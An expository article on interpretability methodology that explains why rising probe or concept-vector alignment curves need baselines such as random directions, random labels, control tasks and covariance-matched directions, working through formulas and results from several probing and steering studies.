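# Baselines and reference plots for concept-specific claims in probing studies

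## What an alignment curve measures and why it can rise for any concept

Probing studies are part of interpretability research, which examines what goes on inside trained neural networks. A probing study picks a concept that people understand, such as part of speech or deception, and measures how strongly the network's internal numbers carry it. Researchers usually repeat the measurement at many layers of the network, or at many moments of its training, and plot the results as a curve. A rising curve can mean that the network has come to represent the concept more strongly, but the same rise can also appear for unrelated concepts. A plot with a single line doesn't show whether the rise is specific to the concept under study. Researchers therefore need baselines, which apply the same measurement to something that should not show the effect.

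### From activations to a curve

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called its activation. Pythia-410M, a small open language model, has 24 layers, and its activations have 1,024 entries each. Its developers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at successive points in training, so that anyone can take the same measurement early and late in training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 of these checkpoints, from training step 1 to step 143,000.

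An alignment score reduces these activations to one number for one concept. One common way to get it is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate small classifier to the activations $h$ of each layer:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $y$ is the label. The probe learns only the weights $W$ and the constant $b$; the network stays frozen. The score is the probe's accuracy on examples held out from training. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases between layers. Plotting accuracy instead of error against layer gives an alignment curve.

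The other common route goes through a concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for the concept. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built such vectors for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite (formality against casualness, for instance). They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of a pair and took the difference of the mean activations:

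$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

$D^+$ holds the stories that express the concept, $D^-$ those that express its opposite, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of story $x$. A new activation then gets a score through its cosine similarity with the vector:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

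Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses a less common score, the distance between the two class means after further training divided by the distance before. Wang and colleagues use another, the share of the gradients' squared length that lies in the subspace where a probe finds the concept. These gradients give the direction in which a small shift of the activations would change the model's prediction error fastest.

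To turn any of these into a curve, a researcher holds the concept and the test texts fixed and varies the layer, the token position or the training step. A concept vector taken from the final checkpoint tends to score low on early checkpoints for every concept, because those directions have not yet stabilized. Fitting the vector or probe afresh at each checkpoint, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the scores being compared then come from slightly different vectors or probes.

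### The problem in one invented case

Suppose that a study follows the concept of deception through a model's training, and its score rises by 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.35. The researchers then apply the same procedure to twenty unrelated concepts, such as colours, weather and kitchen tools, and those scores rise by 0.13 on average. Without that comparison, the deception curve would look like a model learning about deception.

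Deception is the target concept here, the one the study makes its claim about, and the twenty others are reference concepts. The original measurement was correct, and the score for deception did rise by 0.15. But the study's explanation for the rise has lost most of its support, because whatever raised the scores for kitchen tools presumably raised the score for deception too, leaving only 0.02 for anything specific to deception.

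Belinkov (2021) raises the same difficulty for a single score in *Probing Classifiers*, asking whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low and what to compare it to. *Capsule Lens* (2026) provides an example of shared movement. It measured how far the directions of individual concepts turned while a language model was trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. At one late layer, every plotted concept, including "breakfast", "police" and "greeting", drifted between 0.018 and 0.033 in cosine distance from its starting direction. Drift is not the same as a rising score, but anyone who had plotted only "police" would have seen movement and might well have looked for the cause in what the training taught about police.

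### Where a shared rise comes from

Activations do not spread evenly around zero. They tend to share a common mean direction $m$, so that each activation is $m$ plus a remainder $\tilde h$ that depends on the text. The cosine then splits in two:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{m \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|} + \frac{\tilde h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator of the first term does not depend on the particular text. If $m$ grows relative to the remainder, the score changes for every concept vector that is not orthogonal to $m$. The effect can be very large. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), ten sentences on unrelated subjects, from cats to quantum mechanics, had an average cosine of 0.9999 with one another in the final internal state of Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text. Averaging the model's token outputs instead lowered the figure to 0.453, so the result depends heavily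 on where it is measured. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also found that average cosines in transformers, the usual architecture of language models, were far above those of random vectors with no preferred direction.

A difference of means gives partial protection, because $m$ is present in both averages and cancels in $v$. However, $v$ need not be orthogonal to $m$, and any remaining overlap can be positive or negative. A shared rise is clearest for concept vectors built from positive examples only, because they all contain $m$.

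Probes can also pick up the mean direction. Wang and colleagues traced how this happens when a probe has to predict a number whose average is far from zero. Training updates the constant $b$ too slowly for it to reach that average, so the fitting procedure compensates by turning the weights toward the mean activation. On three such tasks, probes trained on randomly assigned target values, which gave them no concept to find, captured between a third and nearly 60 percent more of the gradient than a random subspace would. When the researchers subtracted the average from the targets, the excess almost disappeared.

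Sometimes one or a few entries of the activation vector account for nearly all of a cosine similarity. A cosine is a sum over dimensions, $\sum_i u_i v_i / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, so each dimension's contribution can be computed. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for random pairs of tokens in four language models. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.981, and a single dimension out of 768 contributed 99.6 percent of it. In the last layer, the dominant dimension had a mean of 180, while the others had means near zero. These "rogue" dimensions also correlated strongly with token position and punctuation, which suggests that they could affect a difference of means. If the texts that express a concept are a little longer or more heavily punctuated than their counterparts, that small imbalance could produce a large component in the difference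 vector.

The same phenomenon appears in newer models than those in that study. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes later work on large language models in which single dimensions reach values in the thousands. Some evidence, from one pair of models, suggests that training strengthens the effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a distortion in its similarity measures to dimensions with unusually large values, which dominate more in trained networks than in randomly initialized ones. If the pattern holds more widely, a curve of cosine similarity over training will partly track the growth of a few dimensions. Rescaling every dimension to the same mean and spread removes most of the problem.

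If training doubles the norm of every activation and changes nothing else, the distance between any two class means also doubles, whatever the concept. This doesn't affect cosine similarity, but it does affect the distance ratio in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. That study found large shifts for some concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, and the models' behaviour also changed most on those concepts. Comparing concepts is necessary to see that uniform growth cannot fully explain these shifts, because it would have changed the ratio equally for all of them.

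The curve may also rise because the representation has become better at separating inputs in general. Alain and Bengio found that even before training, random layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 percent to 2 percent. Training usually improves separation further. Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts in the Pythia models, from word frequency to grammatical relations and types of named entity, and probe performance usually rose throughout training.

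*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examined a cosine-based score for the alignment of image and text representations. Given noise as input, four trained models scored between 0.745 and 0.987. With randomly redrawn weights, the same models scored between 0.615 and 0.736, so training had raised every model's score even though the input had no content to align.

However, a rise common to many concepts may still reflect learning specific to each one. The 12 concepts in Pythia are all properties of language, and learning each of them helps a language model predict text. If the model learned all 12 separately, the curves would look much the same as if it had improved in one general way.

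The last source lies outside the network, in the probe and its data. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in images, with 50 positive and 50 negative examples each, and every probe separated its training examples perfectly. This is expected, because when activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a flat boundary can separate the examples under practically any labelling, including a random one. Testing on held-out examples helps, but a probe for a property of words can still memorize a label for each word if the same words recur in the test set.

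Training data can mislead a probe even without memorization. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes on images that did not contain the object but that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing it. These probes detected the object with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. Much of an ordinary probe's success may therefore come from whatever tends to appear alongside the object.

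Memorization can raise a whole curve or change its slope. In the Pythia study, scores on randomly assigned labels barely changed over training while scores on the real labels climbed, so at least there, memorization affected the curve's height much more than its slope.

### The parts of a score

These sources suggest a way to write down the score of concept $c$ at layer or training step $t$:

$$s_c(t) = a_c(t) + \lambda_c\, g(t) + b_c(t) + \varepsilon_c(t)$$

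The term $a_c$ is the part specific to the concept, which is what the study wants to know about. The generic part $g$ is common to all concepts, and $\lambda_c$ allows some scores to respond to it more than others. Whatever the probe and the dataset contribute goes into $b_c$. The noise $\varepsilon_c$ covers the accidents of a particular run or sample of texts. Each comparison gets at a different term:

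| Comparison | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Random directions | the share of $g$ that any direction in the space would pick up |
| Random labels | memorization by the probe, in $b_c$ |
| Unrelated concepts | $g$ as it affects real concepts |
| Surface-cue controls | telltale words, lengths or formats in the data, in $b_c$ |
| Untrained networks | what architecture and input supply before learning, in $g$ and $b_c$ |
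| Matched curves over training | the change in $g$ from step to step |
| Repeated seeds and error bars | $\varepsilon_c$ |

The equation divides a concept's rise into terms that nobody observes separately. In the invented case, 0.13 is a fair estimate of the generic contribution to deception's rise only if the twenty reference concepts respond to $g$ about as strongly as deception does, and if what the model learned specifically about them averages to roughly zero. Both assumptions can fail. A ceiling on scores also distorts the comparison, since a concept that starts at 95 percent accuracy cannot rise by 13 points. Scherbakov and colleagues note that the cosines of different concepts can have different centres and spreads, so they standardize each concept's score before comparing several.

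### Three claims that one curve can seem to support

Readers may draw any of three conclusions from a rising curve, but each needs different evidence. A good held-out score, with memorization and surface cues controlled for, supports the claim that the concept can be read out of the activations. The claim that the change is specific to the concept needs reference concepts, because it is about a difference between concepts. The claim that the model uses the concept in producing its output needs an intervention on the model or some other link to its behaviour.

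Measuring a model's activations does not always show what the model uses to make predictions. Wang and colleagues found that the Pythia models' predictions came closest to plain word-piece frequencies very early in training, at step 128 or 256 depending on the model, and then moved away. Yet probes could read the frequencies from the activations just as well afterwards. Similarly, when Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero, they found that the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions.

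Steering, which means adding a concept vector to the activations while the model writes, comes closer to testing whether the model uses that vector's direction. Scherbakov and colleagues used steering to push the output of three models toward the intended concepts. This shows that the direction *can* influence behaviour, but not that the model relies on it without steering. One way to investigate that is to remove the direction and see what the model can no longer do.

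Specificity is the claim between these two, and the one that the baselines in the table can settle. A change may be entirely specific to deception and still have no effect on what the model writes. Wang and colleagues make this distinction when they warn against citing their own gradient-based score as evidence that the model uses a concept, even after they subtract a random-label baseline from it.

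## Random directions as a baseline

The simplest baseline replaces the concept vector with a random direction and applies the same measurement. Researchers repeat this with many random directions to see what scores arise without any concept. To draw each direction, they fill a vector with $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation, and divide the vector by its length. This makes every direction equally likely, so the distribution is called "isotropic". Researchers can work out mathematically much of how such directions will behave before running a model. The baseline therefore takes little compute, but for the same reason, beating it is often only weak evidence for a concept-specific claim.

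### What chance gives

Take any fixed vector $v$ and turn the coordinate axes so that $v$ lies along the first one. The cosine between $v$ and a random unit vector $r$ is then simply $r_1$, the first entry of $r$. Since $r$ and $-r$ are equally likely, the average of $r_1$ is 0. The squares of all $d$ entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so the average of $r_1^2$ must be $1/d$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(r,v)] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{sd}[\cos(r,v)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

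With the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of 0.031, so about 95 percent of random directions have a cosine between −0.06 and 0.06. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation halves to 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would be very unusual among isotropic directions in either case.

Many scores are quadratic instead, such as the variance along a direction or the share of the gradients' squared length that falls within a subspace. Let $G$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the activations or gradients $x$ under study. A $k$-dimensional subspace with projection matrix $P$ then captures the share $\mathrm{tr}(GP)/\mathrm{tr}(G)$, where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Wang and colleagues derive the expected share from symmetry alone. If every subspace is equally likely, the average of $P$ cannot change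 when someone flips the sign of a coordinate, so its off-diagonal entries must be zero. It cannot change when someone swaps two coordinates either, so its diagonal entries must be equal. The average is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and because the trace of any such $P$ is $k$, the multiple is $k/d$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{tr}(GP)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}\right] = \frac{k}{d}$$

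The result for cosines is the special case of one direction and one vector, where the expected squared cosine is $1/d$.

A single random direction in Pythia-410M should capture about 0.1 percent. A probe for 16 parts of speech spans 15 directions, because only the differences between the class scores matter. The random subspace used as a baseline needs as many dimensions as the probe, and with 15 it should capture 1.5 percent. If the baseline were a single random direction, a 15-direction probe that had learned nothing would seem to capture fifteen times as much as expected by chance.

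### Why real networks scatter more

Both expectations hold even if the activations or gradients are spread unevenly, since $v$ and $G$ can be anything. Unevenness does affect how far a particular random direction's result falls from the average. If a few dimensions hold most of the squared length, a random direction that happens to lean toward them captures a lot, and most others capture very little.

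The participation ratio measures this concentration:

$$\mathrm{PR}(G) = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(G^2)}$$

If $G$ spreads its total evenly over $r$ perpendicular directions and has nothing elsewhere, the ratio is exactly $r$. It works as an effective number of directions. Let $q$ be the share that one random direction captures, divided by the expected $1/d$, so that $q$ averages 1. From the fourth moments of a random unit vector, Wang and colleagues obtain its variance, and from that the noise scale $\sigma_0$ of a $k$-dimensional subspace in bits:

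$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \frac{2d}{d+2}\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}(G)} - \frac{1}{d}\right), \qquad \sigma_0 \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(q)/k}}{\ln 2}$$

Their score, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the captured share to $k/d$. A score of zero is chance level, and each additional bit means that ratio doubles. The second formula assumes that $k$ is much smaller than $d$ and that the fluctuations are modest.

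In Pythia-410M, the gradients had a median participation ratio of about 85, far below the 1,024 available dimensions. For one direction, the variance of $q$ is 0.0215 and its standard deviation is 0.147, which is 0.21 bits after dividing by $\ln 2$. For fifteen directions, dividing by $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.9, reduces this to about 0.05 bits. One random direction therefore typically differs from the expected share by around 15 percent, and fifteen together by around 4 percent.

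When Wang and colleagues kept only the leading direction of their part-of-speech probe, the concept's score rose, but its ratio to the noise scale fell from about 8 to about 3, which made the result less certain. The larger noise scale for a single direction also partly explains why their curves for word-frequency statistics, which use one direction each, fluctuated more than the part-of-speech curve. They also checked the formula against trained probes. Across three seeds, the scores of probes trained on random labels scattered by about 0.8 times $\sigma_0$, so the formula is roughly right for probes trained on labels that carry no concept. The scores of probes trained on real labels scattered by only 0.1 times $\sigma_0$, because these probes recovered almost the same subspace each time.

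The approximation becomes inaccurate with stronger concentration. If all of $G$ lies along one direction, $q$ is distributed like the square of a standard normal variable. About 68 percent of random directions then capture less than the expected share, and the average score in bits is −1.8, although the nominal chance level is still 0. Activations can come very close to this case. When all activations have length 1, $\mathrm{tr}(G^2)$ equals the average squared cosine between two of them. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.981 in one XLNet layer, so the participation ratio of its length-normalized activations can be at most $1/0.981^2$, or 1.04. For such a layer, it is better to draw a few hundred random directions and look at their actual distribution, because the standard deviation describes it badly.

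Averaging over texts does not help as much as one would expect, either. Suppose that a study averages the cosine with one random direction over $n$ texts, and that the activations have an average cosine of $c$ with one another. The spread of that average across random directions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c + (1-c)/n}{d}}$$

For 1,000 texts and XLNet's 768 dimensions, this would be 0.001 if the activations had nothing in common. With $c = 0.981$ it is 0.036, about thirty times as much, because a random direction that overlaps with the activations' shared mean scores all the texts high or all of them low. The curve of a single random direction can therefore sit above or below zero, and it will move as the shared mean grows or changes direction from layer to layer.

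### Removing a random direction

Researchers also use random directions to check interventions. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, an independent researcher's preprint now in its second version, removed concept vectors from the activations of 29 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The 17 concepts included deception, sarcasm and negation, each with about 250 pairs of sentences that did or did not express it. Each vector $u$ was a difference of means scaled to length 1, and removing it, which researchers call ablation, turns an activation $h$ into

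$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Henry then measured how far apart the two classes still were at the final layer, relative to the spread within them. Removing the concept vector cut this separation by an average of 66.3 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for a random direction. In each of 472 combinations of model and concept, removing the concept vector reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions.

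The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,550, but Henry warns against reading it as an effect size. A random direction has, on average, a squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so the random figure mostly reflects the number of dimensions. For the models in the study, $1/d$ runs from 0.020 to 0.195 percent, and the observed 0.07 percent falls inside that range. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio even if the concept vector works no better. The first version of the preprint compared these ratios across model families and concluded that Gemma's high ratio reflected a more precise encoding of concepts, but the second version withdraws this conclusion.

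The perfect record against random directions should also be discounted somewhat. Henry left out 21 combinations in which removing the concept vector had not reduced separation, most of them in two GPT-2 models, so the 100 percent covers only cases where the removal had worked. Also, removing a difference of means reduces the distance between the class means to zero by arithmetic if that distance is measured at the same layer and on the same texts. This would happen even if the texts had been sorted into two groups by coin flips. Henry measured at the final layer, often after further computation, which weakens this built-in advantage but may not eliminate it.

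A concept vector can beat every random direction even if removing it leaves the classes about as easy to separate. In the study's two Gemma models, the vectors beat every random direction for every concept, with an average reduction of 38.6 percent. Yet on Gemma-2-2B, removing the vector left a probe's score for telling the classes apart essentially unchanged, at 0.948 before and 0.95 after. In GPT-2, the same operation lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry attributes the Gemma result to having only 250 pairs, too few to estimate a stable difference of means in a model where the contrast between paired sentences spreads over many more dimensions.

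The second version also corrects a different control and reverses a conclusion. Henry had claimed that a concept vector is best removed just after the layers where its direction is still turning, and that this beat removal at other layers of the same depth by 32.5 percentage points. But the preferred method removed vectors at an average of 2.57 layers, while the control used a single layer, matched in depth only to the shallowest of those. After Henry gave the control one depth-matched layer for each layer in the treatment, the preferred layers won in 53.3 percent of 493 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. Random directions could not have exposed the error, because both sides of the comparison removed concept vectors and differed in where and how often they did so.

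### Adding a random direction

Removing a random direction barely changes an activation, since the activation's component along that direction is usually only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length, where $d$ is the dimension of the activation space. In steering, the researcher sets the length of the added vector, so a random vector can change the activation as much as a concept vector does. The random control is therefore more informative for steering than for removal, and it can have an effect of its own.

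In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be a "social event", meaning one that changes the relations between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct along or against the probe's direction while it wrote. As a control, they added one random vector of the same length at a right angle to that direction. They generated 100 stories per condition at each strength, with matching seeds. The control lowered the share of social events by 6.58 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.81 points at strength 32, and both 95 percent intervals excluded zero. It should have had no effect if behaviour depended only on the component along the probe's direction.

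The choice of comparison therefore changes the estimated effect of the probe's direction, given here in percentage points:

| Strength | Toward social events, against no steering | Toward, against the random vector | Away from social events, against no steering | Away, against the random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.85 | +8.60 | −5.62 | −2.86 |
| 8 | +3.60 | +6.65 | −13.69 | −10.64 |
| 16 | +17.13 | +23.70 | −24.36 | −17.78 |
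| 32 | +26.07 | +33.88 | −32.70 | −24.88 |

At the two highest strengths, the effects hold against both unsteered stories and the random vector. But about a quarter of the apparent reduction from steering away from social events also occurred with the random vector, so a comparison with unsteered stories alone would have included that quarter in the concept's effect. At strength 4, neither direction of steering differed significantly from no steering, but steering toward social events did differ significantly from the random vector.

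That last verdict is somewhat doubtful, because Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction, which they themselves describe as a limited control. The significance test covers variation between stories, but not between random vectors. They also added the vector with only one sign, which leaves two explanations. The vector may have happened to point away from social events, in which case adding its opposite should raise their share. Or any strong steering may disrupt storytelling in a way that reduces social events. A pilot with Gemma makes the second explanation somewhat more plausible, since steering in either direction lowered the share at high strengths, and much of the text degenerated. Telling the two explanations apart would take perhaps twenty random vectors, each added with both signs.

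Two steering directions of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead compares directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences with and without steering. The paper applies this condition to the random direction too in its experiment on making models admit ignorance. The match holds only for neutral text, as the paper points out, and a direction may still be more disruptive on the task itself.

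### Matching the activations' covariance

Most isotropic directions point largely into parts of the space where activations hardly vary. A stricter baseline draws directions with the same covariance $\Sigma$ as the activations, so they tend to point along the dimensions the network uses. One such direction is $X^\top\varepsilon$ scaled to length 1, where the rows of $X$ are $n$ activations with their mean subtracted and $\varepsilon$ is a vector of $n$ independent standard normal draws.

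The expected share of a quadratic quantity then changes from $1/d$ to roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

If $\Sigma$ is the same in all directions, this is $1/d$ again. If $G$ and $\Sigma$ coincide, as when a study measures the activations' own variance, it is 1 divided by the participation ratio. If the activations have 1,024 dimensions and a participation ratio of 85, the value that Wang and colleagues found for gradients, a covariance-matched direction would capture about 1.2 percent of the variance, compared with 0.1 percent for an isotropic direction. The difference is 3.6 bits, or seventeen times the noise scale for one direction, even though no concept is involved. The cosine between two covariance-matched directions would have a spread of $1/\sqrt{85}$, or 0.11, so a cosine of 0.1 between two concept vectors would be ordinary by this baseline,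 even though it would suggest a relationship when compared with isotropic directions.

Matched directions are also preferable in principle for a difference of means, because the method returns such directions when the grouping is arbitrary. If we split a large set of texts into two groups at random, the difference between the groups' mean activations is approximately normal with a covariance proportional to $\Sigma$. It would be isotropic only if the activations varied equally in all directions.

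Other ways of building a concept vector need a different match. Sadeghi and Becker study a family of directions that runs from the difference of means $\Delta\mu$ to a discriminant that corrects for the covariance within each class:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within the two classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives nearly the plain difference of means, and a small one gives more weight to dimensions with little variation within the classes. If the texts were sorted at random and $\lambda$ were zero, the discriminant's covariance would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ (when $\Sigma$ is invertible), so the discriminant would give more weight to the dimensions that count for little in a difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the direction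 that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best, and directions nearer to the difference of means steered better.

Matching can also make the baseline too strict. When half of the texts express the target concept, its direction contributes to the overall covariance, so the random draws will partly contain it. Subtracting each class's own mean before building $X$ avoids this, because the draws then use the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$.

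### A low bar

Beating isotropic directions rules out only the explanation that any direction would have given the same result. Directions unrelated to the target concept can beat them too. For four of the 12 concepts in the Pythia study, including named entities and categories of nouns, probes trained on random labels captured more of the gradient than would be expected of a random subspace. Worse probes could also score higher. When Wang and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on a quarter of the data or less, the probes' peak score against random subspaces rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its value with all the data.

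Failing to beat the random-subspace baseline is also inconclusive. For two properties of sentence structure, the length of grammatical links and the depth of a word in the sentence, probes trained on the real labels captured about as much as a random subspace or less, but probes trained on random labels captured even less.

In the invented deception case, a baseline of random directions would have made the rise for deception look specific to deception, because in 1,024 dimensions the random directions' cosines would mostly have stayed close to zero throughout training. The cosines for unrelated concepts also rose, on average by about four times the spread for random directions, but only a comparison with such concepts would have shown this.

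## Random labels and random concepts as a baseline

Fitting a probe or concept vector to labelled examples can produce a high score by itself, and a baseline of random directions leaves out this step. To include it, researchers run the same fitting procedure on the same activations, but with random labels or example sets that don't correspond to any concept. If the score stays high, the procedure can produce it without the concept.

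### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) built the best-known baseline of this kind in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A flexible probe can do this even if the activations encode no grammar, by memorizing that "dog" is a noun and "slowly" is an adverb.

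To measure how far a probe can get this way, Hewitt and Liang drew a random label for each word type, meaning each distinct word as opposed to each occurrence of it. "Dog" may become an adverb, and it then counts as an adverb in every sentence of the training and test data. They drew the labels from the real distribution of tags, so common tags stayed common. Then they trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, tested it on held-out sentences and subtracted:

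$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

A probe can do well on this control task only by recognizing words and memorizing a label for each. For a word that never occurred in training, it can only guess.

The study used ELMo, a language model from 2018 with a recurrent architecture that transformers have since replaced. On the first layer's activations, the probes scored as follows, in percent (rounding shifts one difference by 0.1):

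| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score about the same on the real labels, but the large multilayer probes beat the linear one by more than 20 points on the random labels. This makes their high scores on the real labels weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels by 12 points while barely lowering it on the real ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not help consistently. With two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

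Selectivity doesn't divide a score into memorized and genuine parts. The linear probe's 71.2 percent accuracy on random labels does not mean that 71 of its 97 points on real labels came from memorization, because real labels follow regularities that may be easier to learn than thousands of arbitrary pairings. Low control accuracy makes memorization an unlikely explanation for a high score, so it is more informative than high control accuracy, which only means that memorization remains possible.

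A second experiment shows how much the results depend on the design of the random task. The probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The answer is a position in the sentence, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The three rules may be easier to learn than English grammar, so the negative selectivity doesn't necessarily mean that ELMo contained no syntax.

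### Control functions

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks are too unlike language. In English, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns a word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. If a share $o$ of the test words is new and the most common label covers a share $m$ of those, the table's accuracy is $1 - o(1-m)$. Choosing probes for selectivity thus means choosing probes that memorize badly, although learning a language requires memorizing words.

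Their alternative leaves the labels alone and simplifies the representation. A control function $c$ replaces each activation $R$ with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. The gain is the information about the label $T$ that this replacement destroys:

$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the activation is known. A probe's prediction error estimates this uncertainty, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

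They applied this to BERT, an early transformer, in 11 languages. One control function used fastText, a method that learns one vector per word from large amounts of text. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because $c(R)$ is computed from $R$ and cannot contain more information than $R$ does. With limited training data, the probe on BERT evidently fell further short of the ideal than the probe on fastText.

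The result also depends on how much information the control function's word vectors already contain. When Pimentel and colleagues gave each word an arbitrary code instead of a fastText vector, BERT's gain became +0.52 bits in Turkish and was positive in all 11 languages.

Pimentel and colleagues also argued that BERT's activations almost certainly differ for any two sentences, so in principle they contain exactly the same information as the sentence. A perfect probe would then measure how much context helps to determine a word's part of speech, which is a fact about language and not about BERT. Networks can still differ in how easily a limited probe extracts the information, but the researchers left the definition of "easily" to future work.

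This argument partly supports the practice it criticizes. Anyone who compares layers or checkpoints needs a limited probe, and selectivity is one way to check whether the limits are tight enough to prevent memorization. A probe can legitimately tag text by memorizing words, but its accuracy is then poor evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Belinkov reports that later work by Zhu and Rudzicz found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

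### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to question whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 percent, against 96.6 on the second), but its selectivity was lower there (26.0, against 31.4). They suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on word identities, which are easier to read from that layer.

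Selectivity rose by 5.4 points from the first layer to the second because control accuracy fell from 71.2 to 65.2 percent, while accuracy on the real labels fell by only 0.6 points. Selectivity can therefore rise because word identity has become harder to decode, even if the concept has become no easier to decode. Plotting real and control accuracy as separate lines, rather than only their difference, makes this visible.

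Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the underlying assumption directly. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorize, it should stay the same when the network changes. They compared GPT-2 with a copy whose parameters they had reset at random. Besides two ordinary probes, they used a prompting method, which learns a sequence of artificial input vectors that lead GPT-2 itself to output the label. These are the accuracies in percent:

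| Method | Trained, real labels | Trained, random labels | Reset, real labels | Reset, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Resetting the network lowered control accuracy for every method, most of all for prompting, so control accuracy reflects the network as well as the probe. Prompting ranks worst by selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But it also learned the least from the reset network, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that it contributes little of its own. The two baselines give opposite rankings because prompting relies on the whole network, even for memorizing the control labels.

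The effect can also go the other way. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained word vectors into an untrained recurrent network and got a control accuracy of 75.7 percent, higher than on either trained layer. The word vectors still made words easy to identify, and the later layers had not been trained to mix in other information. Selectivity remains useful for choosing between probes on one fixed set of activations. To interpret a difference in selectivity between networks or layers, readers need to check both the task accuracy and the control accuracy.

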